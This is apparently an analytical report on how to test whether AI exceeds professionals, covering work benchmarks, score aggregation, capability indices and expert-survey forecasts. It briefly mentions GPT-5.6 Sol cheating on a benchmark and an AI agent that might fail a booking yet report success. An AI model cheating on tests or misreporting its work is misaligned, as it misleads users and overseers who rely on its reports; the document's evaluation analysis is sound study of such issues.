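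In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, and a judge that couldn't open the 3D file would miss this. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help track progress between human evaluations. GDPval's automated grader agrees with human graders 66 percent of the time, only five points less than human graders agree with each other, but that doesn't rule out the same inflation on newer models.

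On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer. On GDPval, as in METR's coding tests, success rates fell as tasks got longer. A time horizon measured in coding is therefore a poor guide to how long a professional project AI can complete. A system that can write hours' worth of code in minutes may still fail to transcribe music that a musician could transcribe quickly.

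### Partial and full credit

A tester also has to decide how much credit to give unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to file an expense claim by working out the amount from messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and responding to a new message that arrives partway through. The average task has about 27 checkpoints, each worth part of the credit.

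The partial score for N tasks is 100 × Σsᵢ/N, where sᵢ is the share of credit earned on task i, from 0 to 1. The full-completion score is the percentage of tasks with sᵢ = 1. In the same test, Opus 4.8 had a full-completion score of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent, so it earned an average of about 43 percent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

The 72.6 percent that OpenAI reports for Astra is not comparable with 20.6 percent, because it is a partial score on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same August release, reports 82 tasks in that subset. The partial scores on the subset are 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2 percent for Opus 5, so Astra leads Opus 5 by only 2.4 points.

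Astra's partial score doesn't determine how many tasks it finished. It completed about 52 percent in full if it averaged 43 percent on the unfinished ones, as Opus 4.8 did, but only about 22 percent if it averaged 65 percent on them.

Which score is more useful depends on what happens to the unfinished work. A colleague may be able to add a missing chart to a report in five minutes, but an expense claim with the wrong amount has to be returned. For the 2023 claim, the tester should report both scores and score experts the same way. The *OSWorld 2.0* tasks would also need changes, because trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of them after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. The tasks therefore test the ability to carry out a complicated procedure more than they test expert judgement.

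### Open-ended analysis

Deciding how to answer a question is a large part of analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers about AI that had been submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

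They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

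The agents could get criticism from AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One paper described a few failed attempts to find a certain kind of useful signal and concluded from them that none existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

Two papers are a tiny sample, and no other researchers attempted the questions in six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a typical researcher under the same limits. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. But their complaints about the methods were specific, so bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when the team repeated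 one of the projects in a different harness. Both models have since been overtaken, so the result is better evidence about mid-2026 than about the rest of the decade.

GDPval shows that models can produce better work than a professional when someone has already set out the task and supplied the files. The agents, by contrast, struggled when they had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

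### What the tests leave out

Professionals often have to find the problem before they can solve it. A client who asks for a cheaper supply contract may really need fewer suppliers. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the NeurIPS study, divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person can take responsibility for. He estimates that building was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mostly test the equivalent of building in other professions.

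GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge that professionals rarely write down, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with a client or a team. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files, so the system at least has to identify the relevant ones, but it can't ask the client questions.

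Someone also has to take responsibility for the work, which means checking it. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times faster than professionals. But a professional needed an average of 109 minutes to review one, and 404 minutes to do the task herself. If she redid everything she found inferior, using GPT-5 saved only about a tenth of her time.

Rare serious errors are even harder to measure, because a win rate counts a dangerous diagnosis and a missing chart as one loss each. Other graders judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If a system loses 60 percent of comparisons and 3 percent of those losses are catastrophic, about one deliverable in 56 is catastrophic. At that rate, 200 deliverables a year would include three or four catastrophic ones. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way,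 so there is no human rate to compare this with. Even a system with no catastrophic errors on 220 tasks could have a true rate as high as 1.4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Narayanan points out that an accuracy of 70 percent can describe a system that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, or one that fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task. The first is much easier to use because people can learn which tasks to give it. His team found that over about two years, models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes consistency and detecting their own failures, rose only five or ten percentage points.

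A good objection to all this is that a lot of real work does come with clear instructions. Junior lawyers and analysts get assignments from people who have already decided what they want, and freelancers get a brief. Experts rated GDPval's tasks an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation. Precise instructions also let AI do very long tasks. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski describes a system that recreated a program whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses this would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. The system had the program's documentation and could check its output against the original.

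Improvement on clear tasks also seems broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks and found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so its results provide little evidence about work that depends on meetings or missing information.

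The reply justifies counting clear tasks towards the 2023 claim, which doesn't require AI to take over a whole job. But experts often write the instructions that make a task clear. A test made up entirely of such tasks would leave out the work of defining them, which is one of the main things experienced professionals do better than beginners.

### Two criteria

Both criteria below add to the draft. In each, three practitioners compare the AI system's work on a task with work by a randomly chosen expert and vote for the better one, without knowing who did which. A tie counts as half a win. On 400 tasks, a system would need to score about 56 percent to meet the draft's margin.

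1. Analysis, for the sciences and for business and finance: each task is an unpublished question with a folder of real data, some of it irrelevant or faulty, and the instructions don't name a method. At least 50 tasks take an expert a week or more. The graders are specialists who have not worked on the question themselves. They first decide whether the main conclusion follows from the evidence, and a report that fails this check loses to one that passes, however well it reads.
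2. Professional reasoning, for law, healthcare and management: half the tasks come with full instructions, and the other half leave out a fact that changes the right advice. An actor who knows the case plays the client and answers written questions from both the system and the expert. The graders choose the advice they would rather put their own name to. They also mark any error that could seriously harm the client, and the system fails if it makes more than twice as many of these as the experts do.

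The limit on serious errors is crude because such errors are rare. If experts make a serious error on 1 percent of 400 tasks, a system with the same error rate would fail by chance about 15 percent of the time, while one with four times that rate would fail about 90 percent of the time. A stricter limit would catch more dangerous systems but also reject more safe ones, and reducing both kinds of mistake requires more tasks.

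## Combining test scores into a verdict on general capability

Once testers have a result for each field, they have to combine them into one verdict. The draft counts the fields that AI wins, but a tester could also average the scores or use only the lowest, and these rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same data.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

Suppose testers divide an AI system's score in each of nine domains by the expert score, so that 1.00 means a tie. The ratios are 1.30, 1.25, 1.20, 1.15, 1.10, 1.05, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30.

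| Rule | Result | Does AI exceed experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of domains above 1 | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| Median | 1.10 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.98 | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.91 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 0.80 | No |
| Minimum | 0.30 | No |

A claim about "most domains" passes, a claim that AI is better "on average" narrowly fails, and a claim about "every domain" fails badly. The 2023 claim uses the word "most", so counting domains fits it best.

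The median always agrees with the count if the number of domains is odd, but can disagree if it is even. With ten domains, AI could lead in exactly five and still have a median above 1, for example if the two middle ratios were 1.20 and 0.95. The draft has ten domains, which is one reason to count wins instead of taking the median.

Averaging ratios has its own problems. If experts score 80 percent on a test, the ratio of the AI system's score to theirs can't exceed 1.25, but if they score 20 percent, it can reach 5, so one very hard test can raise the overall average. The result also depends on which score is divided by which. Suppose AI scores twice as high as experts in one domain and half as high in another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so AI appears to lead by a quarter. Dividing the expert scores by the AI scores gives 0.5 and 2, which have the same mean, so experts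 appear to lead by a quarter. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is 1 either way.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the different means as one family. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

In a power mean of the domain scores, an exponent p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The lower the exponent, the less a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so the arithmetic mean overstates the general intelligence of systems with large gaps.

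Fourati's example is the set of ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. He calculates an arithmetic mean of 58 percent, a geometric mean of 16 percent and a harmonic mean of zero. The 16 percent depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the true geometric mean is zero. To avoid that, Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth would have given about 39 percent.

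Fourati prefers to average the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. He notes that 24 percent is much closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10 to 18 percent depending on the version. But a match with one benchmark is weak support for his method. The leading score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 84.6 percent by February 2026, and models are unlikely to have become so much more balanced in a few months.

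Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses depends on how people want to use the system. A law firm that uses AI for research and people for negotiation loses little if the system negotiates badly. If an employer wants a system to run a whole project without help, the system's weakest ability may decide the outcome.

### Choosing and counting the domains

All nine ratios are available only if somebody has tested all nine domains. Testers can mark programming and mathematics easily, so they are more likely to skip domains where marking takes judgement, and AI may be weakest there. If the two lowest ratios in the example are missing for this reason, the median rises only from 1.10 to 1.15, but the mean rises from 0.98 to 1.14, which is enough for a claim that AI is better on average to pass.

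Near-duplicate benchmarks can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose four benchmarks cover the domain with a ratio of 0.30, and a tester counts each one separately. The list then has twelve entries, the median falls to 0.975, and AI leads in six of the twelve, short of a majority. If three benchmarks cover the strongest domain instead, the median rises to 1.15 and the mean to 1.04. A tester can prevent this by combining the benchmarks within each domain before comparing domains.

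Even a fair count can depend on two close results. Suppose experts score 70 percent on a 400-task test in each domain. In the domains with ratios of 1.05 and 1.10, AI leads by 3.5 and 7 points, but the draft's confidence interval requires a lead of about 7.4 points if the AI and expert scores are independent. The count then drops from six wins out of nine to four clear wins, and the claim about "most domains" fails. A tester who reports only "six of nine" leaves out how close the verdict was to changing.

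### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further than any of these rules by giving each model a single ability number. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The expected score on each benchmark follows the formula from Ho and colleagues, 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using a model's release date or computing power, and publishes C as the model's ECI.

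Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 145 should score just under 50 percent on both. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI but 59 percent on WeirdML. By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166, should score about 99 percent on ARC-AGI and 84 percent on WeirdML.

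The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. Its *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a value means nothing on its own. An ECI of 166 therefore doesn't show whether a system exceeds experts, though the difference between two models' scores is informative.

The formula gives each model a single ability number, C, and a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. Astra has a higher ECI than Claude Fable 5.1 but does worse in software engineering. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

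Ho and colleagues grant that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but they defend the simplification because it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models.

An index can fit many models well and still hide very uneven scores in one of them. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and noise, and one model scores 73 percent on both while another scores 95 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second. Epoch AI's method would give the models almost the same ECI, because it works roughly with the logarithm of the odds of success. That logarithm is about 1 on both benchmarks for the even model and about 3 and −1 for the uneven one, so each model averages about 1. Someone who needs the skill tested by the second benchmark couldn't tell from the index that the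 uneven model is weak at it.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, sorts the benchmarks in the index into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Management, healthcare and law, three of the draft's ten fields, have no group of their own.

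Epoch AI's main argument for a single scale is that benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

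Part of this agreement between tests comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among children aged three to twelve, height and vocabulary rise together, but that doesn't mean a tall eight-year-old knows more words than a short one. Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The tests probably agree less when comparing only current models, which matters more for judging the newest system.

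### Keeping several dimensions

Some researchers keep the profile instead of reducing it to a single number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe, which starts by using rubrics to rate each question on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, which can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

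A language model then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on a scale from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a well-known psychological test, a girl leaves a marble in a basket, another child moves it while she is away, and the subject has to say where the girl will look for it. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

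For each ability, a model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers use only questions whose other demands are no higher than the one they are measuring, so that a model doesn't get a low level for reasoning because it didn't know an obscure fact. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Researchers couldn't see this from an average of the model's levels. The levels also don't change when researchers add other models to the data, which is an advantage over the ECI.

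Zhou and colleagues tested whether demand levels can predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models and scored it by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

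| What the predictor had not seen | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Individual questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 |

The method beat two predictors that used the text of the questions on unseen tasks and benchmarks, though one of them matched it on familiar tasks. But its performance on unseen benchmarks dropped most for reasoning models, which most closely resemble today's leading systems. The researchers think this is partly because the data had too few very hard questions.

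Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the result more generously, as about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 paper's 0.88 for GPT-4o is an AUROC on new questions from familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the AUROC is 0.85. AUROC also differs from accuracy. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be 84 percent accurate for o1 but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

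*A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities separately, which shows where progress is missing even when the total rises. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total rose by 30 points. Reasoning gained seven, mathematics and hearing six each, reading and writing four, vision four, working memory two and general knowledge one. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero, and memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Extending the total in a straight line would give a perfect score before long, even though three of the ten abilities had shown no progress.

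Neither method settles the 2023 claim as it stands, because Zhou and colleagues profiled language models, not experts, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with well-educated adults. But a profile would help explain a result. If AI lost in law, testers could check whether the tasks it failed were all highly demanding in the same way.

### From high scores to general capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. A spelling test with tiny print partly measures eyesight. Anyone who argues from high benchmark scores to general capability relies on four steps:

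1. The system earned its scores honestly on correct questions.
2. It succeeded by using the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure.
3. Those abilities also work on new tasks in the same fields.
4. Fields without good tests would show similar results.

Employers take for granted that someone who passes a bar examination can remember what a client said yesterday. They are almost certainly right, because in people these abilities usually go together. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that hardly any educated adult has. Evidence that a test is valid for people is therefore poor evidence that it is valid for AI.

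Accurate scores are the easiest of the four to get. Scores can be wrong, as when FrontierMath had faulty answer keys and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, but private questions, audits and a review of how the system reached its answers can remove most of the errors.

Testing the right ability is harder. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's questions vary widely in how much they require the ability they are meant to test, and whether they avoid requiring others. In several benchmarks of reasoning about time, the questions required similar levels of that ability, so they couldn't separate weak models from strong ones. The Chinese civil service examination is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also depend considerably on most of the other abilities, so a model that reasons well may fail because it lacks the knowledge.

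A benchmark's name isn't enough to tell what it measures. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on another, because the second demands much more. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature* on 1 April, overstates this by saying that current benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. The benchmarks in the earlier paper vary a lot, and some cover a wide range of difficulty.

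Test scores only partly predict success on new tasks. They predict results on unseen benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.75, less reliably than on familiar material. Even the unseen benchmarks consisted of neat questions with known answers, and results get worse outside that setting. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, and GPT-5 did worse on office tasks when researchers shortened the instructions.

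Whether untested fields would show similar results depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers work on each one to meet customer demand for all of them.

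High scores in six fields are good evidence about an untested seventh in the deep world, but they may be weak evidence in the contingent world, because developers have less reason to work on a skill that no benchmark measures.

Epoch AI looked for evidence of a general ability using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation between models. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, which is consistent with a general ability. But Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater than it was.

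A second, weaker component was high for models that did well on agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps with tools, but poorly in vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

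Other researchers have also disagreed about how many abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one that found three underlying factors and another that found only one. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers hadn't trained for. If models' scores still followed their general ability, that would strongly support the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for.

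For now, the last of the four steps is the weakest. High scores in many fields make competence in an untested field more likely, but they can't replace a test in that field. The draft therefore leaves a field undecided if it has no valid result, instead of giving it the average of the other fields' results.

### Two camps that both expect saturation

Two groups with opposite views of AI's future agree about much of this. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both came out in April 2025. After a workshop that July, the two groups wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in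 Asterisk.

The forecasters expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. They think that by 2027 or 2028 a single system could outscore the best human experts on ARC-AGI 1 through 3 and on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The groups use "saturate" in this forecast to mean that AI matches or beats expert humans, not that scores are close to the maximum. Like OpenAI's "conceivable", the word "possible" makes the forecast impossible to refute, whatever happens in 2028. The groups make a stronger claim in the statement's heading, that most benchmarks "will likely saturate soon", but they don't give a probability.

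Both groups accept a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a system could be superhuman at fixing the issues in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think highly general AI would have to develop through contact with the real world, which limits how fast it can arrive.

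*AI 2027* argues that some benchmarks reveal much more than that. It singles out RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, and HCAST, which supplied many of the tasks for METR's time horizons, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It expects that automation, if it happens, to speed up progress on the remaining weaknesses. Counting from 2025, it considers a fix for failures on simple everyday tasks plausible within five years and probable within ten, so the 2023 claim's deadline falls inside its range of uncertainty, 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a fix to take much longer.

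The prediction the two groups share has held up well so far. In the more favourable of its two harnesses, Astra already needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels, although that baseline comes from members of the public. But this success doesn't help decide between the groups. If each had given saturation a 90 percent chance, seeing it happen should not change a neutral observer's odds on which group is right.

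The evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Human graders accepted the best system's work on only 15.8 percent of Remote Labor Index projects in July 2026, and AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Both findings favour Narayanan and Kapoor. But the leading score on the same index had risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year, which favours *AI 2027*, although longer working time and better tools contributed to the rise. METR's November 2026 update partly supports each side, reporting rapid progress in capabilities relevant to AI research but weaker results where the work required judgement.

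The gap was clearly large in 2026, but this evidence can't show how long it will last. A more useful measure would follow the same work over several generations of models, such as the share of code changes passing automated tests that maintainers would also merge. That share was about half in METR's study. If it rises towards the rate for human code, the gap is closing. If it stays near half while test scores approach 100 percent, the evidence would favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view. METR's estimate of the trend was too noisy to show which is happening.

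The narrow version of the 2023 claim could come true whichever group is right, because it concerns tests on a screen, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do very well on those.

### Good averages and bad worst cases

The joint statement also distinguishes how well a system does on average from how badly it can fail. Neither group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might get lost on the website, book nothing and then report success.

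An AI system can have a higher average score than experts and still be the worse choice. Suppose experts make mistakes on 5 percent of tasks and each mistake costs $200, an average of $10 per task. The system makes mistakes on only 2 percent of tasks, but while most of these also cost $200, one in twenty costs $50,000. Its mistakes therefore cost an average of about $54 per task, over five times the experts' figure.

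In the nine-domain example, people can see from the minimum of 0.30 that they shouldn't use the system in that domain. But a rare disaster can happen even in the domain where the ratio is 1.30, and none of the rules for combining domains would reveal it, because each ratio is already an average. The damage may be small if people can check the work easily, and both groups expect AI to be useful in such cases. They also think it may still be unsuitable in 2029 for settings where failure is unacceptable.

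Raising a score from good to nearly perfect can take a lot of progress. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the ECI formula implies that a model needs about 22 more ECI points to go from 50 to 99 percent, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Reaching 99.9 percent would take another 11 points. The formula may not hold close to the maximum, where faulty questions can limit the score. Still, it shows why a system that has just passed the experts' average may be far from dependable.

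Testers also need many tasks to establish a low failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails disastrously on fewer than one task in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tasks without a disaster. The draft requires only 400 per field. Testers can find dangerous failures faster by trying to cause them with confusing websites, contradictory documents or misleading requests. Experts should face the same traps, since people fall for some of them too. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work.

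## What a median expert forecast says and what it leaves out

Anyone estimating how likely the narrow claim is to come true before 2033 will probably turn to expert surveys, which are usually reported to the public as a single date, such as 2047 for a 50 percent chance. To produce that date, researchers choose whom to invite, word a question, fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Some of these choices can move the date by decades, though others hardly matter.

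### Who is asked and who answers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the numbers for AI Impacts' latest survey, held in December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people they had invited by mistake.

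A survey with a response rate of about 10 percent can easily be biased. Suppose half of all researchers expect human-level AI before 2040 and half expect it later. If those who expect it early are twice as likely to answer, they will make up two-thirds of the replies, and the median will fall before 2040 even though the field is evenly split. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people with the same background can hold different views, and nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think.

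There may also be a bias in the other direction. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The median also depends on which countries respondents come from. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America.

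*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. When the first results came out, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Economists and policy specialists made up more than half of these experts, and only 20 of the people from industry worked at five leading AI companies.

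A small change in an average forecast can hide larger individual changes that partly cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact on society in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

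Even well-chosen experts may not spend long on each question. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls the forecasts he made as a LEAP panelist "formal (if rushed)". He is only one panelist, but people who answer surveys every month are unlikely to build a careful model for every question.

### How the wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 answered the one about FAOL, which covers every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. All four surveys produced a similar gap between the two dates.

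| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A journalist could therefore use the 2023 survey to report that researchers expect machines to surpass people at all work by 2047 (the HLMI date) or by 2116 (the FAOL date). Writers usually choose the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

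The median also depends on the form of the answer. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. It asked the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues report that the 50 percent date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. The headline date of 2047 would have been about 2040 if everyone had named years, or about 2057 if everyone had named probabilities. Asking about the next 40 years may lead to later dates by making a long wait seem more reasonable.

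Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolating from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously, but not a strong one, because the projections were for individual areas, while HLMI requires machines to surpass people in every area and so depends on the slowest one.

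Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the HLMI date moved five years earlier, to 2042. Because 14 months had also passed, the expected wait fell from 24 years to 18. The organisers published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model when they gave the 2042 forecast.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points. For HLMI, the median answers from people who named years were 5 years for a 10 percent chance, 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent. To estimate the chances for other years, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Two numbers determine this curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time.

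If a respondent gives a 10 percent chance by year 5, 50 percent by year 20 and 90 percent by year 50, a gamma curve fits the answers almost perfectly. But no gamma curve passes through all three points if the respondent gives 90 percent by year 200 instead. A curve that matched the first two answers would give a chance of over 99.9 percent by year 200.

In one of the cases Adamczewski found, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one. This could happen because the fitting method minimised the squared difference between probabilities. By that measure, moving from 90 percent to nearly 100 is no worse than moving from 50 to 60, although it is a much larger change in belief.

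These errors had little effect on the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points. He had developed those curves himself, so he had no obvious reason to play down the difference.

### Combining the answers of a divided panel

AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Taking the median probability for each year instead can give very different results when a panel is divided.

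Suppose a panel has five members, of whom two expect AGI soon and three don't.

| AGI by | Each of the two optimists about speed | Each of the three sceptics | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| 2050 | 90% | 5% | 39% | 5% |
| 2075 | 99% | 20% | 52% | 20% |
| 2100 | 100% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The averaged curve reaches 50 percent in about 2072, but the median reaches it in 2100. The optimists on the panel put the 50 percent date in 2035 and the sceptics put it in 2100, so no one on the panel holds the 2072 view.

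If one sceptic joins the optimists, the median date jumps from 2100 to 2035, while the averaged date moves from about 2072 to about 2046. The median is usually stable, but not when a panel is almost evenly split.

Adamczewski found a split like this in the answers about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the probability near zero and another put it near 100 percent. The answers about HLMI also varied widely, but they didn't divide as clearly into two groups.

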